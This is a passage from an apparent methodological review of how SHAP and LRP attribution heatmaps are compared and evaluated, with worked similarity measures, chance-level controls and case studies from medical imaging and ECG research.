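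The researchers tried five replacements for each patch: the darkest value in the image channel, the average background value, a random value typical of the surroundings, a patch from another image, and the patch's own pixels in shuffled order. In images with wide rivers, using the average background value made water count for the prediction and land count against it. Shuffling the pixels reversed these signs in the same images. With the darkest value, nearly everything supported the prediction, land more than water. Water looks dark on radar, so this replacement, which was meant to be neutral, added a water-like patch to the image.

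Schlegel and Hänsch also removed image regions in the order each map ranked them and tracked how well the network still found the water. They scored each map by the area under the resulting accuracy curve, where a smaller area means that accuracy fell sooner. Maps based on the darkest value typically scored above 0.7, so the regions they ranked highest were not the ones the network needed most. Shuffling scored near 0.3 for images with little or scattered water but near 0.7 for images with a lot of it. No replacement was best in every case. Even the low scores for shuffling may be misleading, because shuffling a narrow river destroys its edges, which leads the map to mark the river as important.

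Replacing patches with the average background value, a random local value or a patch from another image gave similar maps. Schlegel and Hänsch attribute this to the dataset, which is mostly land, so all three methods usually replaced a patch with something like land. Because the three methods used effectively the same baseline, their agreement does not amount to three independent confirmations.

Patch size also affected the relevance scores. The patches were squares of 8, 32 and 128 pixels on a side, and smaller patches had smaller scores. A large square over a narrow river also covered its banks, so the score combined the effects of water and banks and could not show which mattered.

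### Settings to fix before comparing maps

A difference in any of the following settings can make SHAP and LRP maps disagree, and researchers can make the maps agree by choosing convenient settings. Researchers should therefore fix the settings before anyone sees the maps and report them with the results.

- Target score. The usual choice for both methods is the class score before the softmax. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* removes the softmax before applying LRP, while SHAP software will explain probabilities if the user passes it a model that outputs them. A feature that raises every class score equally has a positive attribution for the score and no effect on the probability. Lundberg and Lee's own comparison on digits mixed targets: DeepLIFT explained a normalised version of the last linear layer, and Kernel SHAP explained the model's output.
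- Class. On a misclassified sample, the predicted class and the correct class have different maps. For two similar classes, the difference between their scores may be a better target. Arras and colleagues explain the difference between the scores of two verb forms, such as the singular and the plural.
- Feature granularity. If SHAP works on image segments, the LRP relevances of the pixels in each segment should be added up before the comparison. Adding up Shapley values is not equivalent to computing them for larger features. Deng and colleagues use the example of a network that recognises a study by $3 \cdot \text{book} + 2 \cdot \text{desk} \cdot \text{lamp} \cdot \text{book}$. With all three objects present, the book's Shapley value is 3.67. If desk and lamp count as one feature, it rises to 4.
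- Baseline. The report should give the actual values or background set and say how the software fills in missing features. To match LRP as closely as possible, SHAP needs a baseline of zero on the scale of the network's input. If another baseline suits the problem better, the comparison with standard LRP will mix two questions, and some disagreement is to be expected.
- Propagation rule for each layer. This includes the values of epsilon and gamma, the treatment of biases, pooling and attention, and whether the software merged normalisation layers into their neighbours first, as Binder and colleagues assume. "We used LRP" could refer to any of the LRP rows in the table above.
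- Number of SHAP samples. Kernel SHAP and Gradient SHAP are random, and LRP is not. Running SHAP twice on the same sample with different random seeds shows how much of a difference is noise. For estimates that average over random orders of arrival, halving the typical error takes four times as many samples. If two SHAP runs rank the features differently, a low correlation with LRP may only mean that SHAP needed more samples.

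## Choosing samples and judging heatmaps by eye

Most papers that use SHAP or LRP present the results as a figure. Each row shows one sample, with the original input on the left and one or more heatmaps beside it. The reader checks whether the coloured regions lie on the object, whether similar regions recur in other samples of the class, and whether an expert would have looked there too. *A review of evaluation approaches for explainable AI with applications in cardiology* (Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues, 2024) calls comparing explanations with published knowledge "literature-grounded evaluation" and lists it alongside ratings by experts and by lay people. It also reports that most cardiac studies do not evaluate their explanations.

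### What visual inspection can do

Looking at heatmaps is a quick way to find gross errors. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports that heatmaps can mark surgical staples, skin markings, pen annotations and scanner artefacts, and it treats this as a weakness of the maps. But if a network has learned to associate staples with cancer, a map that marks the staples is accurate. A marked artefact suggests that the network uses it but doesn't prove it. In the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, heatmaps marked the watermark even for networks that had never learned to use it for classification. Editing the staples out and running the network again would be a better test of whether it relies on them.

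Some evidence supports checking whether a heatmap falls on the object. *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence* examined four algorithms that diagnose bowel polyps, and all four were more accurate when more of the heatmap covered the polyp. Polyp size may explain part of this, because a large polyp is easier to cover and may also be easier to diagnose. A doctor could still treat a heatmap that misses the polyp as a reason to distrust that prediction.

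Heatmaps can also suggest hypotheses, though this is harder than it may seem. Storås, Andersen and colleagues, in *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, trained a network to predict a person's sex from an electrocardiogram (ECG) and asked doctors whether Grad-CAM maps pointed to recognisable features. They concluded that the maps gave doctors no meaningful information. A heatmap shows which part of an ECG matters but not whether its height, width or timing is important, so a viewer who doesn't know what to look for may learn very little from it.

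### Which samples reach the figure

Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) observe in *Signal or noise?* that ECG researchers rarely evaluate attribution methods on more than a few illustrative examples. Researchers usually pick those examples after seeing the heatmaps.

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2021) compared SHAP and LRP this way in *Automated Explainable Multidimensional Deep Learning Platform of Retinal Images*. They trained networks on photographs of premature babies' eyes to detect retinopathy of prematurity, a disease that can cause blindness. They made heatmaps with seven methods, including DeepSHAP, epsilon-LRP and LRP-Z (the basic rule, called LRP-0 above). The main figure shows three photographs, each with a DeepSHAP map and a map from Class Activation Mapping (CAM), which projects a late layer of the network back onto the image. The LRP maps are in a supplement.

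Two of the three photographs are well chosen because the maps could plausibly have marked the wrong thing. One has a reflection shaped much like the lesion, and the other has bleeding among many artefacts. But the networks classified all three photographs correctly. The main figure shows none of the errors they made on the 7,492 test images for each task, 117 for disease stage and 83 for bleeding. The caption describes the DeepSHAP map as "more fine-grained" than the CAM map. This is a difference in resolution, and CAM would look coarse on almost any network because late layers have few positions. If the DeepSHAP and LRP maps also looked alike, part of the similarity could come from the shared algebra described in the previous section.

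Three samples would be weak evidence even if they had been chosen at random. If 30% of a method's maps mark the wrong region, three random maps will all look fine about a third of the time ($0.7^3 = 0.34$), while twenty will all look fine less than once in a thousand times ($0.7^{20} = 0.0008$). If no map in the figure looks wrong, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63% with three random samples and 14% with twenty, at 95% confidence. Hand-picked samples set no such limit, because an author with thousands of images can almost always find three good maps.

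Figures that show only correct predictions leave out the cases where an explanation is most useful. The Grad-CAM figure in *Multi-class classification of brain tumor using a ResNet101 backbone* shows only correctly classified scans. The network misclassified 4 of its 508 test scans, so the paper had room for a heatmap of each error. It attributes one error, a schwannoma classified as a meningioma, to the similar boundaries of the two tumours. A heatmap of that scan could have shown whether the boundary influenced the prediction.

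*TrustNet*, a 2026 paper on detecting strokes in CT scans, does better because it drew six images at random and discusses correct detections, misses, false alarms and correct all-clears. The maps covered the damaged tissue in the correct detections, were diffuse or misplaced in the misses, and fell on normal tissue in the false alarms. One would hope for this pattern, but six images give only one or two examples of each outcome. Someone who already knows the network missed a stroke will also find it easy to call the map diffuse.

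Random sampling should draw separately from correct and incorrect predictions. If a network is 99% accurate, twenty samples drawn from the whole test set have only an 18% chance of including at least one error.

### What display settings hide

The choice of colours in a heatmap can make very different numbers look the same. The table below uses invented attributions for three regions of one sample. The third region counts against the prediction under SHAP but in favour of it under LRP.

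| Display | SHAP map | LRP map |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attributions | 0.8, 0.2, −0.6 | 4, 1, 3 |
| Each map divided by its largest value | 1, 0.25, −0.75 | 1, 0.25, 0.75 |
| Absolute values, then divided | 1, 0.25, 0.75 | 1, 0.25, 0.75 |
| Negative values removed, then divided | 1, 0.25, 0 | 1, 0.25, 0.75 |
| Clipped at a quarter of the largest value, then divided | 1, 1, −1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Taking absolute values makes the two maps identical, even though SHAP and LRP give the third region opposite signs. Removing negative values hides SHAP's evidence against the prediction. Clipping stops a few extreme pixels from washing out the rest, but it makes the weak second region look as important as the first.

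Dividing each map by its own largest value also hides how strong the attributions are. If the SHAP values were 0.008, 0.002 and −0.006, the scaled map would look the same, so a sample where the image barely affected the score would be coloured as brightly as one where it determined the outcome. SHAP and LRP need separate scales because their attributions add up to different totals, but all samples explained by one method should share a scale.

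Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, handled both samples and scale more carefully than most. Their network classified brain scans as showing Alzheimer's disease or not, and was about 88% accurate on 172 test scans from 30 patients and 30 healthy people. They computed an LRP map for every test scan and averaged the maps separately for correct and wrong decisions in each group. They always explained the Alzheimer's score so that the maps could share one scale. They also summed the relevance within each region of a standard brain atlas. Because larger regions collected more relevance, they divided each sum by the region's volume. As a further measure, they compared each region's relevance with its average in healthy people.

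The maps varied a lot between patients but put much of the relevance on the temporal lobe, including the hippocampus, which Alzheimer's is known to damage. The paper also reports very little relevance for Alzheimer's in healthy people. Part of this result follows from LRP's conservation principle, because a scan with a low Alzheimer's score has little relevance to distribute, whichever regions the network used. The location of the relevance is therefore better evidence than its amount.

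Böhle and colleagues mainly used the alpha1-beta0 rule, for the sensible reason that with stronger negative weighting, healthy tissue near a small damaged area can suppress that area's relevance and make it disappear from the map. They also tested four other settings. The alpha1-beta0 rule never produces blue, so a reader who sees no blue in a map made with it cannot conclude that nothing in the scan counted against Alzheimer's.

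Smoothing makes maps easier to read but can also make them look more alike. *An Explainable AI Exploration of the Machine Learning Classification*, on brain haemorrhages, notes that saliency maps and Input×Gradient look sharp and sometimes noisy, while the averaging in Gradient SHAP makes its maps look smoother. Arends and colleagues smoothed their ECG maps with a filter 31 points (about 62 milliseconds) wide before comparing them, to reduce noise and steady the peaks. Two methods that mark different points within such a window can produce nearly the same peak after smoothing, so researchers who smooth their maps should also show some unsmoothed ones.

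A heatmap can look sensible because of the shape of the input, even if the network is untrained. If the background of a brain scan is exactly zero, standard LRP and SHAP with a zero baseline both leave it blank, so every coloured pixel must fall inside the head. For a white digit on black, every coloured pixel must likewise fall on the strokes. In both cases, the formula guarantees that the map falls on the object. On photographs, the equivalent problem is a map that traces edges, as the maps in the watermark experiment did. Printing the output of an edge filter next to the heatmap lets readers see how much of the pattern can be produced without a network. Randomising the network's weights is a more thorough test of whether the pattern depends on training.

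### Heatmaps that leave out part of the computation

Even a clear heatmap can mislead readers who misunderstand what it shows. The brain tumour paper claims that its SHAP analysis can "strengthen its transparency and clinical applicability", but the SHAP values are for pooled features, not pixels. Pooling averages each internal feature over the whole image, which leaves one number with no position, so the feature's SHAP value has no position either. The paper gives only the general Shapley formula and does not explain how these values became a picture with bright spots on the tumour. It says that Grad-CAM supplies the locations separately, and that the paper relies on visual interpretation because no pixel-level ground truth exists. Its conclusion still says that both methods demonstrated that the model "consistently focuses on clinically relevant tumor regions".

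*Machine-learning—enabled interpretation of tribological deformation patterns in large-scale MD data* (Ehrich, May and Eder, 2025) has the opposite problem. Its network receives an image of a slice through a simulated copper-nickel alloy under friction, and simulation data such as nickel content, pressure and time step. It predicts how the metal is deforming at that moment and which state it will end up in. To explain how the image affects the predictions, Ehrich and colleagues used partition-based SHAP and held the simulation data fixed, because varying both would have taken too much computing.

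For most samples, the maps marked recognisable features of the metal. In many cases, though, the influential regions did not fit the predicted class, and combining the image map with the SHAP values of the simulation data often gave no coherent explanation. The two examples in the figure are called representative, and both have coherent explanations. The failures appear only in the text, which gives no count beyond "many", although few papers report such failures at all.

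One of the two examples suggests a reason for the mismatch. The image shows fine grains and many defects, which points to one kind of deformation, but the simulation data led the network to predict another. The heatmap may correctly show what the image contributed and still look wrong to someone who expects it to explain the whole prediction. Ehrich and colleagues tested the network without each kind of input. Removing the images barely affected accuracy on the final state, but removing either input cut accuracy on the current state by about 40%. An image heatmap for the final state therefore shows a minor influence, and scaling its colours to their own maximum would make that influence look decisive.

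### What expert ratings measure

Having experts rate the heatmaps seems clearly better than letting authors describe their own figures. Salih and colleagues expect experts to judge medical explanations better than lay people do, but warn that expert ratings are costly, partly subjective and often inconsistent with each other.

A more basic problem is that experts can judge only plausibility, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued. Storås, Mæland and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating gradient-based explanation methods for neural network ECG analysis using heatmaps*, trained a network to predict intervals and amplitudes in ECGs, had medical experts rate heatmaps from nine methods, and scored the methods with a computational test that perturbs the input. The methods included Gradient SHAP, DeepLIFT and Input×Gradient, but not LRP. The experts and the test disagreed considerably. Some methods were clearly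 inferior, and the best one depended on which ECG measure the network was predicting.

The task should have suited the experts, since the interval between two waves has a known place in the trace. The disagreement shows that a high expert rating cannot replace a test of faithfulness, although it does not prove the experts wrong, because perturbation tests have faults too. Storås, Mæland and colleagues recommend trying several methods to find the most suitable one. If "most suitable" means the one experts like best, this procedure will select for plausibility.

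Preferences also reflect familiarity. In *Explainable AI (XAI) for Arrhythmia detection from electrocardiograms* (2025), medical professionals preferred saliency maps to counterfactual displays, which show what change in the input would change the prediction. They preferred the maps because these fitted the way they already read ECGs. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of software that recognises genetic syndromes from faces, participants saw saliency maps and separate relevance scores for regions of the face. They rated the two as similarly useful and used the terms interchangeably in their comments. People who do not separate two different kinds of explanation may also miss a subtle conflict between a SHAP map and an LRP map.

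It also matters who rates the heatmaps. In *Explainable deep learning-based classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White electrocardiographic signals*, the cardiologist who "independently reviewed" the maps is a co-author. The paper discloses this, and the cardiologist may have judged well, but a co-author has a stake in the result. *ShapBPT* (2026), which introduces a new variant of partition-based SHAP, used twenty outside raters and hid the names of the methods. The raters ranked four maps from most to least helpful in each of four tasks, with the positions shuffled, and they favoured the new variant. The paper calls the study small and preliminary, but says the data support making the variant the default. Hiding the names removes one bias, but ranking maps by helpfulness still measures preference.

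### Do heatmaps improve people's judgement?

User studies that measure performance give less encouraging results than questionnaires. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found that 37 of its studies (72.5%) used attribution maps. People tended to rate them well. In one study, 97 participants from several medical specialties gave Grad-CAM high marks for understandability and trust. But in one of the studies the review considers most rigorous, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed 82.5% of cases correctly on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The review describes the heatmap's 0.8-point gain as no added accuracy. When a heatmap led a surgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

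*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports much larger gains. Three radiologists read 912 images, first without heatmaps and then with Grad-CAM. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. But because the heatmaps always came second, some of the gain may come from seeing the same images again. The study also had no reading with the AI's prediction alone, so unlike the neurosurgeon study, it cannot separate the value of the explanation from that of a second opinion.

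A heatmap can help by directing attention to a relevant feature. In the facial study, participants who saw explanations improved more on one photograph of a person with Noonan syndrome than those who saw only the AI's prediction. An expert explained that the map drew attention to the downward slant of the eyes, a classic sign. The researchers chose this photograph because the two groups differed so much on it, so it illustrates a possible benefit but doesn't show how common that benefit is.

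All of these studies test whether heatmaps help people diagnose patients. To support a claim about transparency, a study needs to measure whether people understand the model better. One way is forward simulation, where participants try to predict what the model will do. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses this task with plots of time series. Each participant sees heatmaps that overlap by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the region that separates the two classes. Participants first practise with feedback on the AI's real answers, then predict new ones without feedback. Because the experimenters set how correct the maps are, they can measure how errors in the maps affect people's predictions. A study of ordinary SHAP or LRP maps cannot do this, because nobody knows how correct those maps are.

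In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 participants name an object when they can see only the region that a method marked. Each person sees five maps from each of four methods, and the visible regions are the same size, so no method benefits from marking more of the image. This fairly compares how recognisable the regions are to people, but a network may depend on quite different parts of the image, such as a texture that means nothing to a person.

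### A procedure for visual comparison

A visual comparison of SHAP and LRP is more useful if the people running it decide how to choose samples and judge the heatmaps before they see any. The numbers below are reasonable starting points rather than established standards.

1. Draw the samples with a recorded random seed. In each class, take ten correct predictions, ten errors (or all of them if there are fewer) and ten predictions with low confidence. Report the groups separately, since this mix contains far more errors than the model makes in use.
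2. Have an expert mark the expected regions on the raw inputs and write down what would count as a failure. A published rule is better still, because nobody can adjust it afterwards. *ECG feature importance rankings cardiologists vs algorithms* used cardiologists' decision rules in this way to judge rankings from SHAP and other methods.
3. Fix one colour scale per method for all samples, with separate colours for positive and negative values. Print the scale and the sum of the attributions next to each map, and state any clipping or smoothing.
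4. Mix in decoys, such as the map of a different sample and the output of an edge filter. If raters score the decoys as highly as the real maps, their ratings carry no information about the network.
5. Use at least two raters who have no part in the project. Hide the method, the prediction and whether it was correct, and shuffle the order. Raters may still recognise a method by its texture, such as the flat blocks of partition-based SHAP. Averaging every map over the same set of regions removes that clue.
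6. Ask questions that have a right answer. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) uses images with at least two different objects and does not tell its 200 participants which text prompt produced a map. They answer first, then learn the correct target and rate the map. With SHAP and LRP, a rater could guess which of two classes a map explains. If the maps for both classes look the same, the raters will do no better than chance.
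7. Report how many maps passed and failed in each group, along with how often the raters agreed, and publish the map of every sample drawn.

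## Measuring agreement on one sample and across a dataset

Comparing thousands of pairs of heatmaps by eye is impractical, so studies of whole datasets reduce each pair to a similarity score. Several formulas do this, and they can give very different scores for the same two maps. A score also means little without a chance level, the similarity expected between two maps that share no information about the sample.

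### Five measures on one pair of maps

In an invented sample with four features, SHAP gives the attributions (4, 3, −2, 1) and LRP gives (3, 4, 2, −1). Both methods rank the first two features highest, but in opposite orders, and they differ on the sign of each of the other two.

Pearson correlation measures how close the paired numbers come to a straight line. If $s_i$ and $l_i$ are the SHAP and LRP attributions of feature $i$, and $\bar s$ and $\bar l$ are their averages, it is

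$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)(l_i - \bar l)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2 \,\sum_i (l_i - \bar l)^2}}$$

For this pair, the numerator is 7 and the denominator is $\sqrt{21 \times 14} \approx 17.1$, which gives 0.41. Multiplying every LRP value by ten would not change the result, which is convenient because SHAP and LRP attributions add up to different totals. But adding a constant to every LRP value would not change it either, even if that made all the negative attributions positive. On a large image, a few pixels with extreme attributions can also determine the result.

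Spearman correlation replaces each attribution with its rank and then applies Pearson's formula to the ranks. If no values tie, this simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$ and $n$ is the number of features. By absolute value, SHAP ranks the features 1, 2, 3, 4 and LRP ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, so $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. With signed values it is 0.6. Extreme pixels no longer dominate, but the order of the thousand least important pixels now counts as much as the order of the top thousand.

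Top-k overlap is the share of one map's $k$ highest-ranked features that are also in the other map's top $k$. When features are ranked by absolute value, both maps have the same top two, so the overlap is 100% for $k = 2$. It is 0% for $k = 1$ because the maps rank different features first.

Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one. If two sets of size $k$ share $m$ features, the IoU is $m/(2k - m)$, so two sets that share half their features have an IoU of 33%. IoU also works for sets of different sizes, such as the pixels in each map with values above half that map's maximum.

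Sign agreement is the share of features that have the same sign in both maps, which is 50% here. A sign reversal in the top feature counts no more than one in a minor feature with values near zero. When Higgs and colleagues used this measure, they excluded the quarter of values closest to zero because numerical noise largely determines the signs of those values.

| Measure | This pair | What it leaves out |
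|---|---|---|
| Pearson, signed values | 0.41 | The scale of each map, and any constant added to it |
| Spearman, signed values | 0.60 | The size of the gaps between features |
| Spearman, absolute values | 0.80 | The size of the gaps, and all signs |
| Top-1 overlap, absolute values | 0% | Everything except first place |
| Top-2 overlap, absolute values | 100% | The order of the top two, all signs, all other features |
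| IoU of the top two | 1.00 | The same as top-2 overlap |
| Sign agreement | 50% | All sizes and ranks |

An author could truthfully describe these two maps as agreeing completely or not at all, depending on the measure, so the claim should determine which measure is used. Top-k overlap suits a claim that both methods highlight the same regions, provided the author fixes $k$ in advance. Testing a claim that they agree on the evidence for and against a diagnosis requires signed values.

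### Empty backgrounds and neighbouring pixels

Adding 96 background pixels that both methods score as zero, as happens outside the head in a brain scan, raises the example's Pearson correlation from 0.41 to 0.63. The Spearman correlation of absolute values rises from 0.80 to more than 0.999, and sign agreement rises to 98% if two zeros count as a match. The methods still disagree about the original four features as they did before. Researchers should leave out pixels where the formulas force both maps to be zero, or at least report the result with and without them.

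The choice of LRP propagation rule can also partly determine the measured agreement. If the alpha1-beta0 rule prevents negative LRP attributions, sign agreement depends only on how many SHAP attributions are positive and how many LRP attributions are zero.

None of these measures accounts for distance. If SHAP marks a line one pixel wide and LRP marks an identical line right next to it, their overlap is zero, the same as if the lines were at opposite ends of the image. Summing attributions within regions or smoothing the maps before comparing them solves this, but both can make the maps more alike.

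### Chance levels and mismatched pairs

Two random sets of $k$ features out of $n$ share $k^2/n$ features on average. In an image of 10,000 pixels, two random sets of 1,000 pixels therefore share an average of 100, an overlap of 10%. If SHAP and LRP each pick 1,000 pixels at random from the same central 2,500, they share an average of $1{,}000^2/2{,}500 = 400$, an overlap of 40%. A reader who compared that 40% with the 10% would probably conclude that the two methods had found the same evidence, even though they share only a preference for the centre.

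Overlap also varies around the chance level, and it varies more when the marked pixels are clustered. If every pixel were independent, the number of shared pixels would rarely differ from 100 by more than 27. But heatmaps consist of patches. Suppose each map marks ten whole blocks of 10 by 10 pixels, chosen at random from the 100 blocks in the image. The average overlap is still 100 pixels, but in about 6% of cases the maps share 300 or more. The p-value that statistical software prints next to a correlation over pixels is also invalid, because it assumes independent pixels and those of a heatmap are far from independent. Under that assumption, a correlation of 0.05 over 10,000 pixels would have a p-value below one in a million.

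A mismatched-pair control estimates the chance level by comparing the SHAP map of one sample with the LRP map of another, using the same measure as for the matched pairs. Anything the two methods share regardless of the sample, such as a tendency to highlight the centre, patches of a certain size or an empty border, also appears in the mismatched pairs. In the example with the central 2,500 pixels, mismatched pairs would also share about 400 pixels, so the matched pairs would show no agreement above chance.

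The partner should come from the same class as the sample and have the same prediction. Otherwise, SHAP and LRP could agree more on matched pairs than on the control just by following a fixed template for each class. For example, they might always mark the left side for one disease and the right side for another, regardless of the patient. Comparing matched pairs with same-class partners shows whether the methods agree about the individual sample. Also testing partners from other classes shows how much of the agreement is due to class.

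A permutation test turns this comparison into a p-value. The researcher shuffles which LRP map goes with which SHAP map, recalculates the average similarity and repeats this 999 times. If the true pairing has a higher average similarity than every shuffle, the p-value is 0.001. With many samples, even a tiny difference between matched and mismatched pairs will be statistically significant, so the size of that difference is more informative than the p-value.

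*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* (Suh, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how much a chance level can change the interpretation of a score. Suh, Kim and colleagues trained a network to detect premature heartbeats in ECG recordings of about eight seconds. Every beat in the dataset is labeled, so they could measure how well each attribution map marked the abnormal ones. They took as many top-ranked points as there were points in the abnormal beats and calculated the IoU between the two sets. They also counted how often the highest-ranked point fell on an abnormal beat, and they included random attributions as a baseline.

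| Attributions | IoU with abnormal beats | Highest point on an abnormal beat |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.109 | 18.6% |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.116 | 39.8% |
| LRP | 0.138 | 22.5% |
| DeepSHAP | 0.213 | 55.6% |
| Input×Gradient | 0.218 | 57.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.485 | 70.5% |

The first row makes it clear that Kernel SHAP's IoU of 0.116 is barely better than chance. The ranking of the methods also depends on the measure. LRP scores higher than Kernel SHAP on IoU but much lower on the highest point. These figures compare each method with the labelled beats, so they do not measure how well SHAP and LRP agreed with each other.

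The large gap between LRP and Input×Gradient is odd. The two should be almost identical for a ReLU network under the epsilon rule, as Ancona and colleagues proved. Suh and colleagues used a ResNet, which normally has ReLU activations, so the gap probably comes from a different propagation rule or from how the software treated the normalisation layers.

### Noise in sampled SHAP values

The random sampling in Kernel SHAP and Gradient SHAP limits how well even a perfect match can score. Suppose each SHAP run equals the exact SHAP values plus independent noise. If two runs on the same sample have a Pearson correlation of $\rho_{\text{rep}}$, then the correlation between one run and the exact values is about

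$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\rho_{\text{rep}}}$$

With a correlation of 0.64 between SHAP runs, an LRP map that equalled the exact SHAP values would still correlate with a single run at only 0.80. Averaging four runs would raise this limit, called the repeat-run ceiling, to about 0.94.

Researchers can use the mismatched pairs and the ceiling together to estimate how much of the agreement is specific to each sample. Suppose the average correlation is 0.55 for matched pairs and 0.40 for mismatched pairs, and the ceiling is 0.80. Then the sample-specific part of the agreement is 0.15 out of a possible 0.40. Most of the 0.55 doesn't depend on the sample.

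Arends and colleagues adjusted settings such as the number of samples until further changes had no visible effect on their ECG maps. This approach is common, but differences too small to see easily in a coloured plot can still affect a ranking. Running SHAP twice on perhaps fifty samples takes little compute compared with the full study and gives a number that others can check.

### From single samples to a dataset

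Some ways of summarising agreement over a dataset can hide disagreement completely. One is to average the SHAP maps, average the LRP maps and compare the two averages. For example, with two samples of two features each, SHAP might give (1, 0) for the first sample and (0, 1) for the second, while LRP gives the reverse. Both averages are (0.5, 0.5), although the methods disagree on both samples.

Another way to measure agreement across a dataset is to pool all attributions into one list per method and calculate a single correlation. Suppose SHAP gives (10, 11) for one sample and (1, 2) for another, while LRP gives (11, 10) and (2, 1). The correlation is −1 within each sample, but 0.98 over the pooled list, because the first sample has larger attributions under both methods. This can easily happen with SHAP and LRP, because attributions grow with the score they have to add up to.

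Calculating the similarity separately for each sample avoids both problems. It also produces a distribution, which is worth showing in full. An average of 0.5 could mean that every sample has a similarity near 0.5, or that the explanations agree perfectly on half the samples and not at all on the rest. This difference matters to someone deciding whether to trust the map of a particular patient.

The distribution should be split by class and by whether the prediction was correct, because an overall average can hide low agreement on errors. If a network is 95% accurate, and the SHAP–LRP correlation averages 0.70 on correct predictions and 0.10 on errors, the overall average is still 0.67. Suh and colleagues evaluated only correct predictions that the network made with more than 90% probability, so that low scores would reflect the explanation method rather than a poor classifier. That choice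 was sensible, but their results do not extend to doubtful or wrong predictions.

Large classes can dominate an average in the same way. In the test set that Arends and colleagues used, 804 of the 1,351 ECGs showed a normal rhythm and only 37 showed low voltage, so a single average over the set would mostly reflect the normal ECGs.

Summaries across samples also need units that mean the same thing in every sample. Pixel 500 may show part of a dog in one photograph and grass in the next. Böhle and colleagues solved this for brain scans by summing relevance within each region of a brain atlas. For ECGs, *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (2023) combines attributions for single samples with a global analysis that uses concepts from domain experts.

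A confidence interval shows how far the average might move with a different set of samples. If the correlation has a standard deviation of 0.3 across samples, the 95% interval for the average is about ±0.06 with 100 samples and ±0.37 with five. An average of 0.5 over five samples is therefore consistent with a dataset average anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87.

The number of independent samples may be much smaller than the number of maps. The 1,351 test ECGs came from 250 patients (mean 5.4 per patient, standard deviation 11.4), so a few patients must have contributed many ECGs each. In the worst case, where all ECGs from one patient show the same agreement, an average over the 1,351 ECGs is only as precise as one over about 46 independent ECGs. Averaging within each patient first, then resampling patients rather than ECGs to compute the interval, accounts for the repeated ECGs.

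An interval computed over samples applies only to the network that produced the maps. To make a claim about networks of that design, a researcher also has to retrain the network several times and report how much agreement varies between the trained networks.

### Agreement among methods on ECGs

Researchers call the conflict between explanations of the same prediction the disagreement problem. Sarpong and Commey credit the name to Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median Spearman correlation below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey cite a result by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can meet all of a small set of reasonable requirements, and conclude that disagreement is mathematically unavoidable. This is true in general but not for every model, since SHAP and LRP-0 agree exactly on a linear model with a zero baseline.

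Arends and colleagues (2026) examined the problem on a much larger scale, using 873,710 ECGs from 192,257 patients at the University Medical Center Utrecht. Each ECG was a median beat, a single representative heartbeat that software calculates from a ten-second recording. They trained ten networks from different random starts for each of nine diagnoses, 90 in all. The average AUROC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis.

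The researchers used nearly all of the ECGs for training and made the maps from the much smaller test set. Applying twelve methods to 1,351 ECGs and 90 networks gives about 1.46 million maps, close to the paper's total of more than 1.5 million. The study is still large, but the figure of 873,710 refers to the amount of training data, not the number of ECGs explained.

The first of four experiments used Pearson correlation to compare maps from different methods for the same ECG and network. Methods with similar formulas tended to agree. Among methods that compare the input with a baseline, correlations ranged from 0.34 for DeepLiftSHAP (the software's name for Deep SHAP) to 0.96 between GradientSHAP and a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients. Correlations between different families of methods were all low. Spearman correlation gave similar results.

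The study's twelve methods did not include LRP, so it has no direct comparison of SHAP and LRP. The nearest substitute is Input×Gradient, which should practically match epsilon-LRP on these ReLU networks if the software handles the normalisation layers correctly. Input×Gradient correlated moderately with the baseline methods, which include GradientSHAP and DeepLiftSHAP, so SHAP and epsilon-LRP would probably have correlated moderately on these networks too. Other LRP propagation rules could have given quite different results.

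The second experiment measured self-consistency by comparing one method's maps of the same ECG across the ten networks trained for the same diagnosis. Most methods had an average correlation between 0.41 and 0.65. Guided Grad-CAM had the lowest, at 0.29, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, had the highest, at 0.82. The average over all methods varied little between diagnoses, from 0.54 to 0.62. The discussion gives an overall figure of 0.52, which is below the average for every diagnosis, so the researchers must have calculated it differently.

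Arends and colleagues see low self-consistency as a weakness of the explanation methods, because they hold that networks computing the same function should receive the same attributions. But retraining can change what the network computes, and a faithful method should then give a different map. The researchers themselves suggest that different random starts lead to different but equally valid internal representations. Low self-consistency still rules out one common use of heatmaps, discovering medical features from a single network's map.

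Two methods can agree very closely on a pattern that would not appear again if the network were retrained. GradientSHAP and the smoothed Integrated Gradients agreed almost perfectly on the same network, but most methods' maps changed a good deal after retraining.

In the third experiment, the researchers replaced the learned weights of one network, trained to detect atrial fibrillation, with random ones, starting at the output layer and working towards the input. For all methods, the correlation with the original maps fell within the first three steps, as fast as the network's AUROC. The correlation ended near zero for most methods, but not for Saliency (the plain gradient), SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation. Researchers disagree about how to interpret such tests.

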